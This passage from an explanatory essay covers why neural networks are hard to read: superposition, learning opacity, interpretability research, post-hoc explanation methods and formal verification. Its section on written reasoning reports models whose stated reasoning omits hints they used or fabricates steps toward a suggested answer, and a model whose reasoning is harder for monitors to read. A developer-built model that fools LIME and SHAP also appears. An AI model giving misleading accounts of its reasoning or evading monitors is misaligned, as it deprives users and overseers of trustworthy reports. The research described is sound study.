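For three directions in a plane, the formula gives 0.5, so the 120° arrangement is as good as possible. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it gives 0.03. The formula doesn't guarantee that an arrangement this good exists, but it allows for the possibility that features interfere with one another only slightly. With fifty other features present, overlaps of 0.03 would still distort a reading by up to 1.5 if they all acted in the same direction, though they would usually mostly cancel.

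### Evidence from small networks and large ones

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements without being steered towards them. They trained small networks on artificial data, whose features were all known, to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network gave the two most important features a direction each and dropped the other three if all five were present most of the time, but kept all five if they were rare. When all five mattered equally and each was present 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, produced opposite pairs, tetrahedra and the triangle worked out above. Networks without the curve at the end never shared dimensions in this way.

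The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. The researchers could be sure of this because they had invented the features. They say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, whose features nobody knows in advance.

For real networks the argument is less direct. *Representational Capacity* (2026) relies on a study that extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model whose layers have far fewer dimensions. Millions of directions can't all be at right angles in a space that small, so they must overlap, and the paper treats this as direct evidence of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is more cautious and calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Units that respond to several things don't prove it, because a rotation is enough to produce them. Feature-extraction tools can also find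 interpretable features where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues add that these tools may split one feature of the network into several, which would inflate the count.

The more cautious view seems right about what has been proved, although it would be surprising if large networks made no use of superposition when small ones learn it so readily. Weights are hard to read even if superposition isn't widespread, because the features still lie along unknown directions that someone has to find. Widespread superposition would add interference from other features when reading any one of them.

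Superposition also makes it harder to conclude that a feature is missing. In a still smaller example from Shi and colleagues, two rare features share one dimension in opposite directions. A reading that uses the curve recovers both almost perfectly, but the best reading without it explains only half of the variation in each, however rare the features are. A researcher who tried only the simpler method could easily conclude that the network barely represented them.

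### Units in no particular order

The order of the units in a layer doesn't affect what the network computes either. Swapping two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order in which later sums add their terms, so the network's output stays the same. Four units can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so 24 different weight files describe the same function. For a layer of 32 units, such as the two in Stockfish's first network, the number is about 2.6 × 10³⁵.

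The sizes of the weights can also change without changing the network's output, at least with the curve that replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit that turned on at £50 had a weight of 0.2 and a bias of −10. Doubling these to 0.4 and −20 would double the unit's output, but it would still turn on at £50. Halving its outgoing weights would then cancel the difference exactly, so a large weight isn't necessarily an important one.

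Programmers can often rearrange a file of written code, and `delivery_charge` keeps its name wherever they put it. A unit in a network is labeled only by its position. If a developer works out what unit 17 does and then retrains the network from a different random start, the notes on unit 17 no longer apply, and the new network may not contain a matching unit anywhere. This is one reason knowledge about a network's insides doesn't accumulate the way documentation does.

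### Why size makes it worse

A large network is hard to read because its weights only make sense together. A telephone directory can have a million entries and still be easy to use, because each entry makes sense on its own. In a network, the effect of a weight depends on the other inputs to its unit, on whether their sum is above or below the bend in the unit's activation function, and on what later layers do with the result.

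The number of possible combinations of features grows much faster than the number of features. A layer that represents 1,000 features, with five present at a time, can be in about 8 trillion states. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) lists four quantities, each far larger than the one before: features present at once, units, features, and patterns of features. The huge number of patterns gives a network much of its ability, but also makes it impossible to list every case.

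Creel notes that large programs are usually explained with a diagram of the parts and how they connect, but this isn't much help with a deep network, because the parts are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. A diagram of a web shop might have boxes for the basket, payment and delivery, while a diagram of a network would have thousands of boxes all labelled "add up the inputs and apply the curve". The units in the 1986 symmetry network were also unnamed and unordered, but that network was small enough for its makers to explain.

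### Why training produced these weights

Even a complete account of what a network computes would not explain why it computes that rather than something else. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions two philosophers who make related distinctions. Florian Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it learns, and Anders Søgaard distinguishes why an input leads to an output from why the data led to the network's particular weights.

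In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (June 2026), Stein and Raidl call the lack of an answer about training *learning opacity*. They find it striking because a developer has the exact rule by which every weight changes and can run training again and watch, whereas weather forecasters have to approximate the atmosphere and measure it imperfectly. They argue that training is nevertheless hard to understand for some of the same reasons as the weather.

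The result of training depends on the starting weights. In experiments from 2010 that Stein and Raidl cite, researchers drew these weights at random from one of two ranges, and for one type of curve the choice of range changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. In a later experiment, a network learned its task with one way of choosing the starting weights and failed to learn at all with another. Practitioners often can't predict such effects and choose by trial and error.

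The slope for one weight also depends on the current values of the others, so each update affects all later ones. In the tripling example, which has only one weight, a simple formula describes the whole course of training. Researchers have struggled to find a similarly useful theory for realistic networks, so they run experiments and generalise from the results, which may not hold elsewhere.

Finally, the outcome of training depends on the data in ways people can't see by looking at it. Stein and Raidl describe a study in which a change to a single training image, too slight to see, reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples can also matter. In another study, a network learning to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart did better or worse on new shapes depending on how long it was first trained on simple ones such as squares and circles.

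Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be impossible to remove without changing how these systems learn, and that hopes of reducing it may be "a pipe dream" unless developers build readable models from the start. Their argument about training is persuasive, although much of their evidence about starting weights compares whole methods of drawing them, which is a larger change than a slightly different number. The step from there to opacity in general is weaker, because people can study a trained network even if they couldn't have predicted what training would produce. Rumelhart and his colleagues, for example, could explain how the finished symmetry network worked without a theory of why training had produced it. Stein and Raidl also leave open whether sensitivity to the data rules out explanations that cover many cases of training at once, because they know of no studies that have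 tested this.

Conventional programs also have a little of the opacity that comes from learning. For example, it is hard to explain why one number in Stockfish's old king-safety code was exactly 183. But that code had comparatively few such numbers, and each had a name beside it.

### Written software that nobody could read

Experts can also fail to understand conventional software that they maintain. Creel discusses climate models, which scientists build up over many years from separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. When the parts don't fit together, someone adds a patch that makes the program work but has no basis in climate science. After enough patches, the program no longer quite follows the algorithm in its documentation, and even the people who wrote it may not know exactly what it does.

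Reading code can also miss plain mistakes. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation with two widely used cosmology packages, one written in C and the other in Fortran. The results disagreed, and comparing them uncovered coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. People test neural networks in much the same way.

The UK Post Office's Horizon system is a much more serious case. Horizon was a conventional accounting program, supplied by Fujitsu, that the Post Office began using in its branches in 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and others lost their savings covering shortfalls that did not exist.

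The subpostmasters could see the shortfall on the screen, but not enough of the underlying data to find its source. They had no access to Fujitsu's log of known errors. They also did not know that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In one case in 2015, Horizon recorded a single £8,000 transfer four times, which left a branch apparently £24,000 short. Fujitsu's engineers traced the repeated entries to a fault in the program.

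The wider pattern came out when 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The case forced the release of the error log and thousands of incident reports, which expert witnesses used to work out which faults could have affected branch accounts. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

In Burrell's terms, the harm came mainly from secrecy, and it was worse because most subpostmasters, lawyers and judges were not software experts. The subpostmasters needed run transparency, an account of what the program had done in one branch on one day. Horizon is a good reason not to assume that software is open to the people it affects just because a person wrote it. Its code was readable, but subpostmasters weren't allowed to read it or the records kept about it.

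The Horizon case is a poor argument for considering neural networks as transparent as conventional programs. Disclosure worked there because Fujitsu's engineers had already described many of the faults in words and could connect them to what the program did. An open-weight model's weights are already public, but they don't contain a description of any fault. A network can also have every kind of opacity at once, if the company that runs it keeps the weights secret and could not explain them anyway.

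That combination gives organisations a convenient excuse. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, since those who use an algorithm to make decisions also choose it, and may prefer one that lets them avoid accountability. The paper adds that useful disclosures are often possible even when nobody can explain the model. A company that uses a neural network can log the network's errors, as Fujitsu did, and show the log to the people affected. They could then see that others had received the same wrong answer, which the subpostmasters took years to establish, even if no engineer could identify the weights responsible.

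## What researchers can read inside a trained network

A log of a network's errors can show where it goes wrong, but finding the rule it follows requires *interpretability research*, the study of a network's insides. Researchers have recovered almost the whole method that one small network learned for a kind of addition. In large language models, they can trace parts of how the model produces some answers.

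### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Addition *modulo* 113 is like adding hours on a clock that runs from 0 to 112. After 112 the count starts again at 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37 instead of 150. A person would write a program for this in two lines.

```python
def add_mod(a, b):
    return (a + b) % 113
```

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to do the same job and then worked out how the network did it. It was a small *transformer*, the type of network used in today's language models, with about 227,000 weights. It received each number as one of 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

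The trained network represents each number as an angle. If each step from one number to the next is a turn of 14/113 of a circle, or 44.6°, then 3 is at 133.8°, and adding 3 means turning by a further 133.8°. Since 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns, 150 and 37 end up at the same angle, without the explicit `% 113` that the program needs.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it can't simply add two angles. It uses a formula from school trigonometry:

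$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$w$ is the angle turned per step, $2\pi k/113$, and $k$ is the *frequency*, the number of full turns in 113 steps. A similar formula gives the sine. The last part of the network scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

With only one frequency, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the correct one. For 100 + 50, where the correct answer is 37, the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998 with $k = 14$, because the eight steps of 44.6° between them make almost one full turn. The network therefore combines five frequencies. If all five count equally (in the real network some count more than others), three of the 113 possible answers score as follows.

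| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

### How the researchers checked their account

The first clue was a pattern of regular waves in the weights attached to the 113 symbols. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were present to any extent, and the later parts of the network used five of those. But a pattern in the weights doesn't prove that the network depends on it, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network to test whether it did.

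Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so most of the rest was noise. Replacing 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with short formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, raised the loss by only 3%, and the network got just as many answers right. Blocking the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

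Their account also explained a sudden improvement during training. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them rose quickly to nearly 100%. By following the five frequencies, the researchers found that the method had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400, which the test results alone did not show. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers, because the training procedure also penalised large weights and the trigonometric method needed less weight. In this case, the researchers could explain a good deal about how training produced the method, as well as the method itself.

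The account is not quite complete, since the short formulas fit 433 units well but not the other 79. A reader can see at a glance that the Python function adds, but Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to establish the same for the network, even though they knew the right answer for every input.

The method appears in more than one network design. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports finding it in a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time. But nobody has a comparable formula for most of what a language model does, so researchers first have to find out what its internal numbers represent.

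### Sparse features

The features in a language model lie along unknown directions, which probably overlap because of superposition. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to find these directions. It takes the numbers from one layer of the language model, converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list. In its simplest form, its loss is

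$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $x$ is the original list of numbers, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt one, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which can't be negative. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for using features.

The three arrows A, B and C, spaced 120° apart in a plane, show why the penalty is useful. If the layer's output is B, the autoencoder could rebuild it from B alone with a strength of 1. It could also use A, B and C with strengths of 1, 2 and 1, because the three arrows cancel when added in equal amounts. Both descriptions are exact, but their total strengths are 1 and 4, so the penalty favours the simpler first one.

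The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the feature. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest when B has a strength of 0.9. The autoencoder also has the harder task of learning the directions of the arrows from examples. People then label each feature by reading passages of text in which it is strong. If those passages are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, the label is easy to choose.

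Researchers at Anthropic use a related method to follow a language model's calculations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which predicts the output of the units in each layer instead of reconstructing its own input, so its features can replace those units. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred were active for any one token.

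The substitution is far from exact. In a smaller, 18-layer test model, the version with features chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that obvious words would not inflate the result.

### From features to a graph

To explain one token of an answer, the researchers run the prompt through the original model and record which features are active. They add the difference between the features' predictions and the real numbers as separate error terms, which makes the totals match exactly but which nobody can interpret. They also hold fixed the model's *attention*, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. The input to each feature is then a plain sum:

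$$\text{input to feature } t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $t$. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The error terms and the tokens of the prompt contribute in the same way. An *attribution graph* shows the features as points and these contributions as lines between them.

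The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of lines. The researchers therefore remove the features that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, and the graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. It may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of lines, so the researchers group related features by hand until it is small enough to read.

For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the indirect route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered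 "Sacramento".

In a medical example, the researchers found the kind of explanation a doctor might want. The prompt described a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper right abdomen. When asked for one more symptom to check, the model suggested disturbed vision. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. These were textbook symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues caution against trusting a model's medical answers based on such a graph.

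### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by several routes at once, whereas people learn at school to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. One route estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", which gives a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit by combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9", which gives a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

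Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the effect of particular features.

| Features the researchers suppressed | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |

In both tests the model kept roughly the right size but got the last digit wrong, which supports the idea of separate routes. Adding 9 + 9 could explain the final 8 in 98, but the same reasoning would have made the last answer 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

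When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method, including carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, and nothing that corresponded to carrying. They explain that the model learned to add and to describe addition by separate processes. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were correct, while its descriptions imitate those that people have written. A user who believed the description would be wrong about how the model reached the correct answer.

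The same last-digit features appear in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they help the model predict the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. This reuse resembles the way a programmer might write an addition function once and call it from many places.

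### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rate is their own impression, based on prompts they chose, and they say it is difficult to quantify. It also doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of the model, because even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does with the prompt. The graphs show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why.

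The work is also slow. A trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, plus time for checking. Each graph explains one token, so tracing every token in a 500-token answer would take at least three months of full-time work. That may be worthwhile for a single dangerous answer, but the researchers think it very likely that their method would miss the important step, so a search that found nothing wrong would give them little reassurance.

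### Doubts about sparse features

Other teams have tested whether sparse features are useful for practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. They compared sparse autoencoders with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples. Training one is a search for a single direction, much like the search for known chess concepts in AlphaZero. The probes worked better and needed less computation. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this result.

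*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders had looked promising for finding misleading cues and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. The researchers did not rule out that sparse autoencoders might be useful for other tasks.

Linear probes are worse than sparse features in one respect, because researchers have to decide what to look for and collect examples of it. Nobody would have trained a probe to detect the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 without already suspecting that the model added that way. Sparse features can suggest such hypotheses for researchers to test by other means.

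The features that sparse autoencoders suggest may not be the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features were all known, and it recovered only 9% of those features. Nobody can run the same check on a real model, because its true features are unknown. Anthropic's researchers change features and watch the output, which can expose a feature that has no effect but can't reveal one that the method never found.

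### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a different way of reading a model's internal numbers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a small change to the numbers in a middle layer would affect the numbers in the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

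Here $h_\ell$ is the model's list of numbers for a token at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the list in the final layer, for the same token or a later one. Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores belong to words that the model is ready to output, now or later. The researchers call this the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes. Because the results are words, nobody has to label millions of features.

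One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in successively later layers.

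Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of these directions were active at a time, and that together they never explained more than 10% of the variation in a layer. But they can still have a large effect on the model's output. In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split the internal representation of each item into the part that the lens could read, about 6% or 7% of its variation, and the rest. When they swapped only the readable part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

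The lens is less informative about what the model does routinely. When the model processed a Spanish passage, the lens often showed the word "Spanish", whatever the task was. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it named French as the language of the passage and, when asked for a famous author in that language, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Yet when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So a word can appear in the lens without being used for the task. A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. For example, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, but the lens showed no character count unless a question required one.

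In a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, does not involve these representations. The lens gives mostly meaningless results in the first third of the layers, and its basic form misses concepts that need more than one token. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face's website, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

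Researchers can't combine the 10% of variation with the quarter of prompts from 2025 to estimate how much of a model they understand. The 10% is how much of the variation in the model's internal numbers a set of directions can reproduce, and the quarter is the share of prompts where an investigation succeeded. Neither figure covers why a model responds as it does across all its uses.

### Explanations from outside the network

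Looking inside a network takes a lot of work, so many people use a separate method to produce an *after-the-fact explanation* once the model exists. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

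Suppose LIME is used to explain the delivery charge for a £20 order at the online shop where delivery is free over £50. It might test orders between £15 and £25. The shop charges £4.99 to deliver each of these, so the best-fitting line is flat, and the explanation is that the order total has no effect on the charge. This is correct for orders of around £20, but useless to a customer who would have spent another £31 to get free delivery.

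SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. It measures how much the output changes as each input is added, using typical values for the inputs not yet included, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. For a bank's model that scores loan applicants, this shows how much each detail about an applicant raised or lowered the score.

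| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the applicant | 20 |
| High income | 50 |
| No late payments | 30 |
| Both | 90 |

High income adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 45. The payment record adds 10 or 40, so its share is 25. Together with the starting 20 points, these shares add up to the score of 90. But a different model that always added 45 points for income and 25 for payments would produce the same explanation for this applicant, even though the two models would give 50 and 65 to someone with only a high income. The explanation divides one score fairly, but the applicant can't tell from it which rule produced that score.

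A model's developer can also exploit these methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built to decide by race when given real people's data, but by an irrelevant property when given the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations could therefore point to the irrelevant property and conceal the use of race.

For images, a *saliency map* highlights the pixels that most affect the output. The basic version continues backpropagation down to the input, which gives a slope for each pixel instead of each weight. A bright area over a lung shows that those pixels affect the output, but not whether the network is responding to disease or to the exposure of the X-ray. Some maps depend little on the network's trained weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced those weights with random ones.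 The basic maps changed, as they should, but some more elaborate methods produced nearly the same pictures.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that anyone who knows the language can follow. The model uses each token it has written when it produces the next, so this text can affect the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this when they removed the most active directions that they could read with their lens. Sonnet 4.5 then did much better on mathematical word problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once. They think the model was storing intermediate results in the text instead of in its internal numbers.

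The written steps can still leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

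Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer to a math problem, choosing a value for an intermediate step that would lead to that answer. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. A reader could have caught this by redoing the calculation, but many written arguments can't be checked that way.

Developers nevertheless monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, since it is much easier to read than weights. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information.

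## What opacity costs in testing, repair, certification and giving reasons

When monitoring reveals that a system has gone wrong, its developers have to find the cause, correct it and make sure that the correction hasn't broken anything else. Maintaining written software involves the same steps, but they take a different form when the software is a neural network.

### One fault, two repairs

Suppose the online shop with free delivery over £50 receives a complaint. A customer bought £55 of goods, used a £10 voucher and had to pay £4.99 for delivery. The finance department confirms that vouchers shouldn't affect whether an order qualifies for free delivery.

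If the shop uses a written program, a programmer can enter the same order, get the same £4.99 and trace the calculation back to the faulty line.

```python
charge = delivery_charge(basket_total - voucher)
```

She deletes `- voucher`, adds this order to the program's tests and runs them all again. Each test pairs an input with the right answer, so a failure points to something the change broke. She can also search for every other place that uses `charge`. The tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, but only one line of the program has changed.

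The fault is just as easy to reproduce in a network, but no line of code subtracts the voucher, so the developers look for the cause in the training data. They might find that only 40 of 100,000 past orders involved a voucher, or that staff had wrongly charged for delivery on most of them. They add or correct examples and retrain the network. They can't be sure they found the cause until they see whether the fault has gone, and it may disappear for £10 vouchers but not for £20 ones.

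Retraining can alter every weight, so the developers need to check everything the network does. Suppose the old network got 100 of 10,000 test orders wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. The new network might have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. To find out, the developers have to compare the two networks' answers on each order. Some differences may be unrelated to the correction, since a new random seed can also change a network's answers.

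The shop could instead write a rule that overrides the network and makes delivery free whenever the goods cost more than £50. Such a rule is quick to write and easy to read, but it works only when someone can state the exception exactly. Developers can also go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but they then lose whatever the update had improved.

### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

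Software engineers use the term *technical debt* for the extra work that a quick solution creates later. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that learned systems build up a great deal of it. They worked at Google, where they had found the systems in use fairly quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. One of the main reasons, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that adding an input, removing one or changing the range of its values may change the weights on all the other inputs. The same applies to changing the choice of training data or almost every setting of the training procedure.

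A formula with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose that a shop learns to predict postage from

$$\text{postage} = w_1 + w_2 h,$$

where $h$ is 1 for a heavy parcel and 0 for a light one. If a light parcel costs £3 and a heavy one £5, training gives $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 2$. If the shop stops recording which parcels are heavy, the formula has only $w_1$ left, and the squared error on the same two parcels is lowest at $w_1 = 4$. Nobody meant to change the price of a light parcel, but the prediction is now £1 too high.

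One model can also come to depend on another's mistakes. Suppose a shop's network overestimates delivery times by two days, and another team trains a second model to correct its estimates. The second model learns to subtract two days. When the first team fixes the network, the shop starts promising parcels two days too early. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a point where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

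Sculley and colleagues give another example, in which a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to a model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, although the model still relies on them for some products. Conventional programs can have hidden dependencies too, but compilers and similar tools can trace which pieces of code use which others. Sculley and colleagues found that tools for tracing dependencies on data were far less common.

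Their paper describes their experience and does not measure how much more the repairs cost. One of its examples is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code, rather than a learned model, behaved unexpectedly. They argue that learned systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and some additional ones.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

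A program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried, but a mathematical proof can cover all inputs. One of the best-known proofs of this kind is for seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system, which controls memory and keeps other programs apart).

The seL4 project's developers wrote a specification in formal logic of how the kernel must behave. According to the project, the proof of functional correctness shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as the specification states. For some types of processor, a further proof extends this to the binary that the machine runs. Other proofs show that one program cannot alter another's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information without permission. Not every version of the kernel has all these proofs. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked the reasoning from the security properties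 down to the C code.

The proofs depend on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware has to work as its makers describe. About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and some 1,200 lines that start the kernel have to be correct. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

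The developers report that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every category of the kernel's unverified code. These are the project's own figures, but the contrast is more convincing because the same people built and tested both kinds of code within one system.

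The developers still run hundreds of tests for every change. Some of these check whether the specification describes what the developers intended, because code that perfectly matches a wrong specification can still do something nobody wanted.

### How a solver checks a small network

A trained network is a mathematical function, so people can sometimes prove things about it without understanding how it works. Suppose that a network with two units has learned approximately the right delivery charge, $c$, for an order of $t$ pounds, where $t$ is between 0 and 100:

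$$c = 4.99 - 4.99\max(0,\ t-50) + 4.99\max(0,\ t-51)$$

The shop wants to be certain that the charge is never negative. A *solver*, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, could begin with rough limits. The first unit's output is between 0 and 50, and the second's is between 0 and 49, so the charge must be between −£244.51 and £249.50. These limits don't show whether the charge can be negative, because they allow combinations that can't occur, such as a first unit at 50 and a second at 0. The solver therefore considers separately the cases where each unit is on or off.

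| First unit | Second unit | Order total | Delivery charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | £0 to £50 | £4.99 |
| On | Off | £50 to £51 | Falls from £4.99 to £0 |
| On | On | £51 to £100 | £0 |
| Off | On | Impossible | None |

The formula is a straight line within each case, so the solver only has to check the two ends. The charge is not negative for any possible order in the range. If the shop asked for a proof that delivery is always free over £50, the solver would return a counterexample, such as an order of £50.50, which costs £2.50 to deliver.

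Each unit can be on or off, so two units have four combinations, and each additional unit doubles the number. With 300 units there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that avoids most of this work. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a unit temporarily break the rule that replaces negative sums with zero, then adjusts the values to try to satisfy it. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only if repeated adjustments fail.

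They tested it on 45 networks, each with 300 units, for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and gives a score to each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property required that the network never advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu case.

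### What the best solvers can handle

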